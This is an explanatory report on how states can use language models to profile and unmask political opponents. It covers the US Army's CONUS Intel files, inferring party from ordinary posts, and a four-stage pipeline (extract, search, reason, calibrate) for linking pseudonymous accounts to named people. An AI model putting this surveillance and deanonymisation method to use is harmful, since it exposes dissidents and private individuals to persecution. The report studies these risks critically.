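# Language models as tools for profiling and identifying political opponents

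## How governments look for political opponents and what language models change

A language model is a general-purpose AI system that reads and writes text, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Qwen. People use them to summarise documents, answer questions and sort correspondence. A state can use the same abilities against its political opponents, meaning anyone it treats as a threat because of their political views, speech, protest or association, whether or not they are active in politics. Much of this use is profiling, which means inferring a person's traits, views or likely behaviour from data about them.

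Governments searched for opponents long before language models existed, and other kinds of AI already help them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six AI systems in six countries, including number-plate readers in the United States, face-recognition vans in the United Kingdom and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a Chinese policing system. According to the paper, AI can extend the reach of authoritarian practices, lower their cost and make it harder to see who is responsible, but it does not give rise to them. Breaking the search for opponents into six steps helps show where a language model fits.

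1. Collect: the state gathers posts, messages, informers' reports, location records and the like.
2. Read: someone works out what the material is about and puts aside the bulk that does not matter.
3. Infer: from what a person wrote or did, someone draws a conclusion about what that person thinks or may do next.
4. Identify: someone attaches a name to an account, a text or a face.
5. Rank: officials decide whom to pursue first, since they can seldom pursue everybody.
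6. Act: the state questions, arrests, deports, dismisses or intimidates.

The order of these steps can vary. Police who already have a name may start there and work back to the person's views. A language model can take over much of the reading, inferring, identifying and ranking, because all four consist largely of handling text. The state still has to do the collection and coercion. A model can help someone write a program that gathers public posts, but it cannot compel a phone company to hand over records or arrest anyone.

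### Reading by hand: the US Army and CONUS Intel

During the Vietnam War, the US Army monitored and infiltrated civil rights organisations, anti-war demonstrations and women's liberation groups under a programme called CONUS (continental United States) Intel. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that the programme had about 1,500 agents and files on 100,000 Americans or more, but both numbers are uncertain. Outlook India's *Close Encounters of the Lower Tech Kind* traces the agent count to a dissertation by Christopher Pyle, the former Army intelligence captain who exposed the programme in 1970, while The Harvard Crimson's *The Surveillance Scene Everyone Must Know* (1970) put it at 1,000. The figure of 100,000 comes from *Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972), by the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights. The subcommittee's staff called the figure a guess,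 made after allowing for duplicate files and files on the dead.

The programme included all six steps. Agents posed as reporters at rallies or rode to Washington on buses full of protesters, and the FBI, local police and newspapers supplied more information. Analysts at Fort Holabird in Maryland sorted the reports into files. Their inferences could be very loose. The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us* describes a dossier on Adlai Stevenson III, then treasurer of Illinois. Stevenson had expressed support for the activist Jesse Jackson, Jackson had ties to civil rights and anti-war groups, and the Army suspected those groups of ties to violent radicals. For identification, the Army had "mug books" with the photographs, addresses and affiliations of about 1,000 people. A Pentagon office, the Counterintelligence Analysis Branch, condensed these into a "Compendium" of the people and groups it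 thought significant. The Army opened its data to those who could act on it, including police departments, the Passport Office and government employers.

The branch had 15 people working on the United States in 1968. At the height of the programme it received about 1,200 field reports a month, a third of them from the Army's own observers, plus a stack of FBI reports a foot and a half high every day. The Intelligence Command began to computerise its files and had entered about 117,500 documents by the end of 1969. According to The American Scholar, millions more were waiting. Even if only two million were waiting, the computer held about one document in eighteen.

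That backlog is better evidence of how much work the reading took than the number of agents is, since most agents spent their time watching and reporting. The computers did little to reduce the backlog because they worked on codes and index entries. Somebody had to read each report and translate it into codes before the Fort Holabird machine could use it, and the machine's instruction books listed more than 750 codes for organisations alone. In 1971, the computer specialist the Army sent to explain the coding to the Senate staff was unable to do so.

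The Army's files were poor. Staff of the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights took the names of 100 well-known Americans from one command's computer, looked for them in the Fort Holabird print-out, and found only 22. Most of the entries for the 100 were incomplete, which the staff thought might be due to a lack of manpower. Their main impression of the files was of "utter uselessness", and the Army's general counsel called them "the most worthless damn things I had ever seen".

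A language model would probably have fixed the backlog and the missing entries, since those came from too few people reading too much paper. But the Army also took a good deal of police information on civil rights groups at face value, some of it from racist forces in the South, and its commanders assumed that foreign-trained agitators were behind the riots. A model that read the same reports under the same assumption would have produced the same suspicions sooner. The files also didn't have to be useful to do harm. Senator Sam Ervin, who chaired the subcommittee, thought they were worthless to military commanders but still a "clear and present danger" to the privacy and freedom of thousands of citizens.

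### From keyword lists to questions in plain language

In the decades that followed, phones, bank cards and apps automated the collection of data on where people went, whom they talked to and what they bought. Understanding what people said still required a person to listen and make sense of it. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, an essay from December 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier calls the first activity "surveillance" and the second "spying".

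Governments can also buy data they once had to gather, in quantities too large for any staff to read. US Special Operations Command bought location data harvested from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide, and several branches of the US military have reportedly paid for access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. Just Security cites both cases.

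Before language models, three kinds of tool automated some of the search for political opponents. The simplest is a keyword list, which flags any text that contains certain words. Schneier calls censorship of this kind coarse and easy to bypass. A writer can avoid being flagged by swapping one word for another, and a journalist who quotes a banned slogan is flagged along with its supporters. Record matching links databases through shared details such as names or telephone numbers. US immigration authorities have used a tool of this sort, Palantir's FALCON-SA, to find unknown connections between people and organisations. Matching doesn't work on records that have no identifier in common. A trained classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into fixed categories, such as "criticises the government" and "does not". It can catch wordings that nobody put on a list,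 but people must first label the examples, often thousands of them, and label more for each new question.

A general language model removes most of that preparation. The official describes in ordinary sentences what to look for, and the model searches reports, transcripts and posts without an analyst first sorting them into fields. To look for something else, the official only has to rewrite the description. Just Security gives hypothetical examples of queries an analyst might run on a collection of data, such as who in it holds "unAmerican" views or who is likely to attend a protest against the immigration authorities. A model can also sometimes identify a person from the substance and style of their writing, even when the data contain no name or number.

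Before ChatGPT appeared, Laura Weidinger and colleagues published a taxonomy of risks from language models that listed "illegitimate surveillance and censorship" among the malicious uses. Hussain (2026) summarises the argument in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*. Monitoring a population had taken a great deal of human labour, but GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could be turned into a serviceable text classifier with only a few examples. A state could therefore screen people's writing for political dissent at scale and at low cost, and people who believed they were being watched would begin to censor themselves.

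Schneier's essay made much the same case to a wider public after ChatGPT had shown what such models could do. He acknowledged that the tools missed important things and got others wrong, but argued that human listeners do too and, unlike the tools, cannot be copied a million times. These were forecasts based on what the technology could do in general. They did not establish how often a model would be right about a particular person, and answering that question requires a few terms from statistics.

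### Measuring a search for people

Suppose that 100,000 people live in a city and 100 of them are organising a protest movement. The base rate, or the share of people searched who are actual targets, is 0.1%. The police run a system that gives every resident a score based on their posts and flags anyone who scores above a threshold the police choose. It flags 80 of the 100 organisers. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 people, producing 999 false positives.

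Recall is the share of all true cases that the system finds: 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of those flagged who really are organisers: 80 out of 1,079, or about 7%. The F1 score combines the two in a single figure between 0 and 1, by the formula

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.14 here. The formula pulls the result towards the lower of the two, so a system cannot earn a high F1 score by flagging everybody. Plain accuracy is a worse guide. This system classifies 99% of the city correctly, and more than nine in ten of the people it flags are the wrong ones.

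The police can flag fewer bystanders without improving the system. They can raise the threshold, though they will then miss more organisers. Or they can search a smaller group in which organisers are common, say 1,000 people who came from all over the country to a meeting, 200 of them organisers.

| Search | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
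| Whole city, low threshold | 80 of 100 | 999 | 7% | 80% | 0.14 |
| Whole city, higher threshold | 50 of 100 | 100 | 33% | 50% | 0.40 |
| The meeting, low threshold | 160 of 200 | 8 | 95% | 80% | 0.87 |

The first and last rows describe the same system at the same threshold, with only the base rate changed. A good F1 score from a test in which a fifth or a half of the people were true cases is therefore a poor guide to how well a system would perform in a search through a whole population, where true cases may be one in a thousand.

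The choice of threshold depends on how mistakes affect the person who sets it. Just Security points out that an analyst may be more afraid of being blamed for ignoring an important flag than for acting on an unimportant one, which pushes thresholds down and false positives up. People also tend to assume that a system's output is right. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%, so a threshold that relies on a model's stated confidence will let through more mistakes than it seems to.

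### Three ways to use a model

Who can notice or stop such a search depends on where the model runs. When an official uses a company's chatbot, the text passes through the company's servers, so the model can decline the request and the company can investigate the account. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool. The tool was meant to find human rights demonstrations and report them to the Chinese authorities. According to Hussain, the operators also had ChatGPT translate protest announcements and write sales pitches. Banning an account does not take back code the user has already copied.

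The maker of an open-weight model has much less control over how it is used. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers, where the maker has no account to close and no log of requests to check against its usage policy, the published rules on what the model may be used for. The maker's only remaining influence is whatever it trained into the model before release. But a government that uses the model this way has to find the hardware and staff itself.

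A government can also contract to have a model built into its own systems, next to the data it already holds. The company can then limit how the model is used, but mostly in advance, through the terms it signs. Anthropic's Claude entered the US military's classified systems in a pilot programme whose contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to blacklist it from defence contracting, and Anthropic sued. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Pentagon's chief technology officer saw no need for further restrictions, arguing that law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security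 objects that the Pentagon does not count the records it buys from data brokers as surveillance, so a model could still be used to analyse them.

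## Inferring political views from ordinary writing

People who never write about politics still leave clues to their political views, because those views tend to go with tastes, beliefs and ways of life. In the United States, religious people are more likely to be conservative and young people to be liberal. Cars, music and hobbies are also linked to political views, but more weakly. A language model can learn these associations without being taught each one, because it is trained to predict the next word across a vast amount of web text. If supporters of one party mention a singer more often, for example, the model can learn that pattern.

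Each clue in a person's writing is only weakly related to their politics. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compared the tweets of 3,938 American Twitter users who had placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. The group of words that best separated the two ends of the scale concerned prayer and gratitude, and very conservative users wrote them more often. Its correlation with ideology was 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Between moderate conservatives and moderate liberals, the best group of words reached only 0.12. A model therefore has to combine many such clues to infer one person's views with any accuracy.

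### Personal attributes before politics

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first thorough study of how well language models infer personal attributes from ordinary writing, did not cover political views. It gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. In one example, a commenter complains about a junction where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 concludes that the writer comes from Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes, and one of its top three guesses was right for 95.2%. After a commercial tool had deleted every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

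However, the researchers inferred the reference answers from the Reddit users' comments, without asking the users themselves. The accuracy figures cover only the 1,066 answers of which the researchers were at least quite certain. Eight attributes for each of 520 people would make 4,160 answers, so GPT-4's score covers about a quarter of them, the ones a careful human reader could also infer. The study is stronger evidence about how much time and money profiling takes. The labelling took the researchers about 112 hours, and they estimated that a model would need about half an hour, or 1/240 of the time, and one hundredth of the money.

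Later systems also show their evidence. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a profiler that names the posts behind each inference. It correctly inferred 86.7% of the attributes in a set of synthetic profiles and cited evidence for more than 98% of its predictions. When the researchers deleted the cited posts, its success fell much further than when they deleted the same number of posts at random. They wanted to help people find the few posts worth rewriting, but an official could use the same citations to justify opening a file on someone.

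Clues to a person's politics may also be scattered across several posts. In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) invented 50 social media users, modelled on patterns in 318 real accounts from Instagram and the Chinese platform Rednote, and planted personal facts, including political tendency, in their posts and pictures. Only 8% of the planted facts appeared outright, and 63% could be inferred only by connecting several posts. The researchers chose that mix, so it doesn't measure how much real accounts reveal. Their best system was an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as web and map search. It beat the next best by 25% on a score that gives more credit for precise and sensitive facts, and its largest gains came where it had to connect posts.

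### The test on Debate.org and Reddit

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on users' writing from two sites. One was Debate.org, where pairs of users argued for and against a motion and could state their party in their profiles. The researchers selected 3,511 users who had stated a party, 1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats, and used the 22,265 arguments they had posted on 23 subjects, ranging from politics and religion to music.

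Reddit profiles don't include a party, so the researchers labelled users by the partisan forum they commented in, Republican for r/Conservative and Democratic for r/democrats. They drew 1,000 users from each forum whose comments other members had on average voted up, and had 1,992 left after discarding comments that were too short or too long. To check the labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the two forums and guessed each writer's party. Their guesses matched the labels 85% of the time on average, and their majority vote matched 92%.

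The researchers then collected up to 100 recent comments by each user from Reddit forums other than the two that had supplied the labels. They combined each user's comments from each forum into a single text. GPT-4o sorted the forums into the same 23 subjects, and every subject except politics counted as general.

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, made the guesses. Neither was trained on the labelled users. For each text, the model had to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" and state its confidence from 1 to 5. The reported score is the average of the F1 scores for the two parties, so a coin flip would score about 0.5.

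The models did only somewhat better than chance on single texts. GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. The scores rose when the researchers judged each person on several texts and counted only the model's most confident guesses.

| GPT-4o's F1 score | Single texts | Whole users, most confident guesses only |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, general subjects | 0.619 | 0.685 |
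| Debate.org, politics | 0.711 | 0.750 |
| Reddit, general subjects | 0.606 | 0.799 |
| Reddit, politics | 0.776 | 0.829 |

General writing on Reddit revealed users' political views almost as well as political writing did, probably in part because the average user had about 21 general texts and only two or three political ones.

### Combining weak guesses about one person

Several weak guesses about a person's party can combine into a more accurate one. Suppose a model guesses a woman's party separately from her writing in each of three forums and gets the same answer each time. Such guesses are right 60%, 65% and 70% of the time, which correspond to odds of 1.5 to 1, about 1.86 to 1 and about 2.33 to 1. If the two parties are equally common and the guesses are independent of one another, the odds multiply to 6.5 to 1, or a probability of 87%.

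A guess that is right half the time has odds of 1 to 1, so it doesn't change the result of this calculation. In a simple majority vote, it makes the result less accurate because it counts as much as a better guess. Suppose the woman has 21 texts. The model guesses correctly 50% of the time from the 18 about cooking and laptop repairs, and 80% of the time from the other three. An official who picks one text at random gets the right answer 54% of the time. A majority vote is right 66% of the time over all 21 texts, and 90% of the time over only the three informative ones.

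The method only works if the model is more confident about informative texts than about the rest. In the study by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o scored around 0.5 on the texts where it was least confident and above 0.8 where it was most confident. A model that is consistently overconfident can still rank its guesses usefully. On general Reddit writing, the method kept an average of 2.4 texts per user and ignored the other 19 or so.

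The rise from 0.606 to 0.799 comes from both pooling a person's texts and discarding most of them. The researchers also repeated the test on half of the Reddit users after filtering out texts that sounded political, and here the effects of the two steps can be separated. GPT-4o scored 0.578 on single texts, 0.613 with a majority vote over all of a user's texts, and 0.722 with only the most confident guesses. Pooling produced about a quarter of this gain, and discarding the less confident guesses produced the rest.

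Guesses about a real person are rarely independent. If a churchgoing Democrat writes about faith in three forums, the model may mistake them for a Republican three times for the same reason. Multiplying the odds from those guesses would then make one mistake look like strong evidence.

### Which subjects reveal most, and what older classifiers could do

Politics was the most revealing subject on both sites, but on Debate.org religion came very close. GPT-4o scored 0.750 on users' arguments there about politics, 0.742 on religion, 0.698 on science and 0.687 on health. Sports, music, fashion and films revealed less. Largely the same subjects were easy or hard for both models, and the ranking was fairly similar across the two sites. On Debate.org, scores tended to be higher for subjects whose texts resembled political ones or that shared many users with politics.

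GPT-4o was also more confident in guessing a writer's party when the text mentioned Tesla or Taylor Swift than when it mentioned pennies or foods. Some words associated with high confidence, such as "abortion", were about equally common among supporters of both parties. An analyst couldn't infer a writer's party by counting such words, so the model must have drawn on how people used them.

Some of the Reddit forums labeled "general" were political. They included r/MarchAgainstNazis, listed under society, and r/Anarcho_Capitalism, listed under philosophy. Repeating the test without the texts that a classifier flagged as political only partly solves this problem, because the classifier had an F1 score of just 0.67 and must have missed some political texts.

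Lee and colleagues also trained older kinds of classifier on labelled texts from the same sites. On single general texts, GPT-4o did only slightly better than the best of these, scoring 0.619 against 0.612 on Debate.org and 0.606 against 0.579 on Reddit. Its advantage grew at the level of whole users, mostly when the researchers used GPT-4o's confidence scores. They gave the older classifiers only a simple majority vote, on the grounds that these produce no such scores. At least one of them, logistic regression, does produce a probability that could serve the same purpose, so a fairer comparison might have shown a smaller gap. GPT-4o's clearer advantage for a state is that it needed no labelled texts.

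### Other models, other countries

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, so newer models may well do better, although no model can find a clue that isn't in the text. *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (Sucu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2, on posts from an American political forum whose users had declared themselves left or right. Given a single post, the models were right only 34% to 42.5% of the time, which is worse than a coin flip and suggests that they often failed to pick a side. With a summary of the user's earlier posts, they were right 53.5% to 74% of the time.

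The summary included a guess at the user's political leaning, which gave the models much of the answer. The setup still fairly represents how an official with a file on somebody would work, and the file would not need to be long, because the gains levelled off after 10 to 20 well-chosen posts. But the best result was only about five points above the 68.5% that researchers had reached on the same forum in 2008 by analysing who quoted whom.

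Evidence from countries with other party systems is thinner and comes from different tasks. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used data from Brazil, where participants chose between pairs of policy proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Six models, trained further for the task, predicted these choices from profiles of the participants, not from their writing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models beat a simple rule based on each person's stated political orientation. They also predicted choices between two proposals from the same candidate with 65% to 77% accuracy. This matters for profiling because such predictions can help identify the issues on which someone disagrees with their own political camp.

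*Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) compared a model's placement of members of Switzerland's multiparty parliament with their voting records. The model placed the Social Democrats too far to the right and was worse at distinguishing among them than among members of other parties. Ordinary voters in such a system are likely to be even harder to place, because they lack the long public records that politicians leave.

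None of these studies tested people living under a government that punishes dissent. Peng and colleagues came closest, learning from Rednote accounts but testing on invented people. *Position* (2025), a survey of research on privacy and language models, found that only 5.8% of the published work dealt with inferring personal attributes from indirect clues.

### Who was missing from the tests

The people in these tests had made their politics easy to find. Debate.org users had publicly stated their party, and the Reddit users had won approval in a partisan forum. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such people are more willing than average to reveal their political alignment and that the results may not apply to others.

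*Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (Cohen and Ruths, 2013) compared politicians, users who named a party or leaning in their profiles, and "modest" users who mentioned politics occasionally but gave themselves no label. Methods with a reported accuracy above 90% were about 65% accurate on the modest group. Even that group was unusual, since the researchers had to go through 10,000 accounts to find 262 people whose views a human reader could make out. They thought that many if not most Twitter users never expressed a political view.

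Those classifiers learned from labelled users, and some of the drop came from training on one kind of person and testing on another. A general language model avoids that problem, but ordinary writing still gives it few political clues. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B told left-wing from right-wing statements with 98% accuracy in one collection and 84.5% in another, but those statements were written to express a political position. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), only about 14% of users used openly partisan vocabulary. A language model still gave every user an ideology score, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of two older methods (0.13 and 0.09). The model may have picked up real signals that the older methods missed, but nobody can tell how many of its scores were noise without asking the users.

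### Party preference and dissent

A government could correctly infer someone's party and still not know whether that person opposes it. Both American parties are legal and have tens of millions of supporters, and a model can learn from the many web discussions of what each side eats, drives and listens to. An authoritarian government wants to know who might organise a strike or pass documents to a foreign journalist, and such people may vote for the ruling party or belong to it. A farmer who petitions over confiscated land and a student who circulates banned essays may have no tastes in common for a model to learn. Such people are also rare, which would lower the model's precision.

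Forcing a model to choose between political labels hides the people who fit none of them. The models in the study by Lee and colleagues had to name one of two parties for every text. About one in ten of the Twitter users whom Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues surveyed called themselves apathetic or chose "other", and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Police who ask a model to sort people into loyal and disloyal will also get an answer about people who are apathetic or fit neither category.

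The American tests are closer to actual use where the government punishes support for a rival party. An elected government that keeps opposition voters out of public jobs needs to guess which party each person supports, and in a country divided into two hostile camps, that task would be much like the one in the American tests.

How officials set up the model can also affect what they find. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and checked whether the conclusions matched those based on human labels. With the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. The risk of a wrong conclusion exceeded 65% with some set-ups for classifying ideology and framing, compared with 5% for detecting humour. Where no real difference existed, the researchers could produce a statistically significant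 one in 94% of cases just by choosing among their models and prompt wordings. These are errors about groups, so they don't translate directly into errors about individuals. But a ministry convinced that some province or profession is disloyal could keep adjusting its question until a model's labels supported that belief, perhaps without anyone intending to cheat.

People who fear the state avoid certain subjects, praise officials they despise, or use irony that only friends will recognise. A model that takes such writing at face value will misclassify some opponents as loyal. But caution is an imperfect defence, because people are bad at judging what their writing reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only slightly better than chance. Someone who has deleted every remark about politics may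 not recognise the clues that remain.

Repression also makes the accuracy of such a system hard to measure. Lee and colleagues could use the parties that people had named on Debate.org because naming one was reasonably safe. Where people can lose their jobs for giving the wrong answer, they mostly tell a survey what they think they ought to say. The police could instead check a model against their own files, but those files record whom they suspected. A model that reproduced those suspicions would score well even if many of the suspects had never opposed the government.

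## Finding the person behind a pseudonymous account

Police who have inferred an anonymous critic's views must still identify the critic before they can question them. They do this through deanonymisation, which means linking a pseudonymous account or text to a named person, or to another account of the same person. Sometimes a government can order a platform or phone company to hand over the subscriber's details. If the platform is abroad or the subscriber gave false details, investigators may have to work from what the person wrote.

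### Why pseudonyms used to protect people

A few ordinary facts are enough to identify most people. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, date of birth and sex together identify about 87% of the US population. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov took film ratings that Netflix had released without names and matched some of them to public profiles on the film site IMDb.

Most pseudonymous accounts still stayed safe, which Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, attribute to the cost of identifying their owners. Older methods needed data already in tables, such as dated ratings. Without it, a skilled investigator had to spend hours on each account, and few targets were worth that. Someone who read all 600 comments by a forum user might well work out that the writer teaches chemistry in a certain town and has twins, but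 nobody would pay an investigator to do this for ten thousand accounts.

Language models make identification easier even when the data is in tables. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Netflix experiment with agents that had only plain-language instructions. Each agent received a few of one user's ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered, and had to find that user among 1,000. With only two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right user 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the purpose-built method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, both models and the older method were right at least 97% of the time, so the agents' main advantage was that they didn't require the expertise the older method did.

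### Four stages, tested on Hacker News and Reddit

Lermen and colleagues divide the work into four stages.

1. Extract: a model reads a user's posts and condenses them into a short profile.
2. Search: a program converts every profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the candidates whose numbers are closest.
3. Reason: a stronger model compares the closest candidates with the profile and picks one, or none.
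4. Calibrate: the system scores its confidence in each pick and discards those below a threshold.

Their simplest experiment left most of this work to an agent with web search. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so their true names were known. They then removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the agent a summary of each user's posts. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. It therefore identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000. Results on two small groups of Reddit users were weaker. The agent named 13 of 25 academics correctly and five wrongly, and 9 of 36 people discussing software careers correctly and one wrongly.

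The larger experiments used the four stages and could vary the threshold. In one, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, much as a security service might look for the secret account of an activist it already knows. With the threshold set so that 99% of the matches were right, the system found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix method.

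| Test | Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Reddit film forums | All four stages | 8.5% | 2.8% |

The comparison puts the older method at a slight disadvantage, because it was designed for ratings and here was applied to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages. But most of the gain at 99% precision came from the reasoning stage, and that result doesn't depend on which method is used for comparison.

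The Reddit film test was much harder. The researchers took 9,781 people who had posted both in the main film forum and in smaller ones, treated the two sets of posts as separate accounts, and kept only their opinions of films. At 99% precision, the system matched 2.8% of them. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of those who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

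In a third test, the researchers kept each Reddit user's comments on every subject and split them into an earlier and a later half, a year apart. The system matched about a third of the users at 99% precision among 10,000 candidates. The test roughly resembles the case of someone who abandons an account and opens a new one.

### How the test sets favour the method

Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high, for two reasons. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page expect to be read under their own name, so they mention their employer and their old university, and the researchers left such details in. The halves of a split Reddit account also resemble each other more than a dissident's public and secret accounts would, since the dissident has reason to keep subjects and tone apart. The size of any overestimate is unknown because, for ethical reasons,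 the researchers did not try to unmask any genuinely pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit user.

They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real use, because a well-calibrated system has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an average account. Even if they are right, precision can fall. Suppose the system correctly names 450 of 1,000 test users and misnames five, which is 99% precision. If it correctly names only 20 of 1,000 cautious dissidents because they leave so few clues, and still misnames five, precision drops to 80%.

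### When the person may not be on the list

In the tests above that searched a fixed list of candidates, the right answer was always on the list. Police looking for the author of an anonymous blog can't count on that. Let π be the share of searches in which the person is among the candidates. Let R be recall, W the share of those searches that end with the wrong person, and F the share of the remaining searches, where no right answer exists, that produce a name anyway. Then

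precision = πR ÷ (πR + πW + (1 − π)F).

A hypothetical system has a recall of 45% and gives a wrong name in 0.5% of searches, whether or not the person is on the list. Its precision is 99% if the person is always on the list, 47% if the person is on it in one search out of 100, and 8% if the person is on it in one search out of 1,000.

The police can raise the threshold to compensate. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one search in 10,000 had a right answer, a version of their system would still find 9% of those people at 90% precision. That estimate looks fragile because their test was too small to confirm it. In a million such searches, 100 would have a right answer and the system would find nine of them, so it could return only one wrong name and still be 90% precise. The researchers measured wrong names on 5,000 searches that had no right answer. One mistake there would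 correspond to 200 wrong names in a million searches, so the estimate must come from a threshold at which the test produced no mistakes. Zero mistakes in 5,000 is statistically compatible with a true rate of about one in 1,700, or 600 wrong names in a million.

The number of candidates matters less. When the researchers expanded the Hacker News candidates from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68% to 55%. They extended the trend and projected recall of about 45% for a million candidates.

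Identifying an anonymous author is much harder without a list of candidates. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, gave an agent based on GPT-4.1 a news article without its byline and asked for 20 possible authors. Using web search and its own knowledge, the agent included the true author in 1.2% of 1,000 cases. With a database of journalists and samples of their work, it did so in 78.1%. A security service that already keeps files on known dissidents, including their writings, could build a similar database, though it wouldn't include first-time critics.

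A model may be able to identify very prolific writers without a separate database of their work. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 an unpublished 125-word passage. The model named Piper as the most likely author. ChatGPT and Gemini each guessed a different well-known writer, so a model can also attribute a text to a real person who didn't write it. Piper has published a great deal, and the result is weak evidence about people who haven't.

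### Interviews with the names removed

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with unnamed professionals about how they used AI, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work and had an agent look for the publications. The agent found the right ones for six of the interviews. Some of the publications were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Lermen and colleagues later ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists Anthropic had interviewed and judged nine of its identifications correct and two wrong.

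Li reported the findings to Anthropic, which replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic did not publish the true names, so both studies had to check their matches by hand and could not measure how many people the agents had missed.

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) solved that problem by using generated interviews about 822 real people whose names were known. These people had introduced themselves on the Reddit forum r/IAmA, and a model wrote the interviews from details on the web pages they had linked to. Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings, some without web search. The best five identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which a government could run without their developers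 seeing how it used them.

The models could offer several names for each interview and had to rate their confidence in each. For the six strongest configurations, 18% to 45% of all names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those given with high or very high confidence. An official could therefore use the ratings to discard most of the wrong names without knowing anything about the people concerned. The ratings weren't equally reliable for every model. Names that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave with "high" confidence were right only 44% of the time, against 97% for "very high", and an official who hadn't tested the model would not know to distrust its "high" ratings.

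Finding the right page was harder than recognising the person on it. Once an interviewee's name appeared in a search result, the models identified them 91% of the time, but even the best searcher found the name for only 53% of the interviews. Three open-weight models also identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees without searching, using what they had learned in training, so taking down a web page would not protect someone from a model that had already learned its contents.

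Everyone in this test had a public presence, and many were journalists, filmmakers or company founders. Results still depended on the kind of public record each profession leaves. Counting only confident answers, the configurations found 51% of the professors on average but 6% of the actors, who share their film credits with large casts. Wen and Li also searched all 1,250 real interviews, mostly with a smaller model, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up in repeated runs. They could not confirm those matches against true names and may have missed others. A state trying to identify a random group of protesters, most of whom have no professional website, would probably achieve a rate closer to 3.4% than to 48%.

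### Linking conversations with a chatbot

People also reveal a lot about themselves to chatbots. Ko and colleagues selected 30 ChatGPT conversations that touched on private matters, masked the names, and gave them to an agent with web search. The agent identified one person, one of at most 12 possible users whom the researchers knew.

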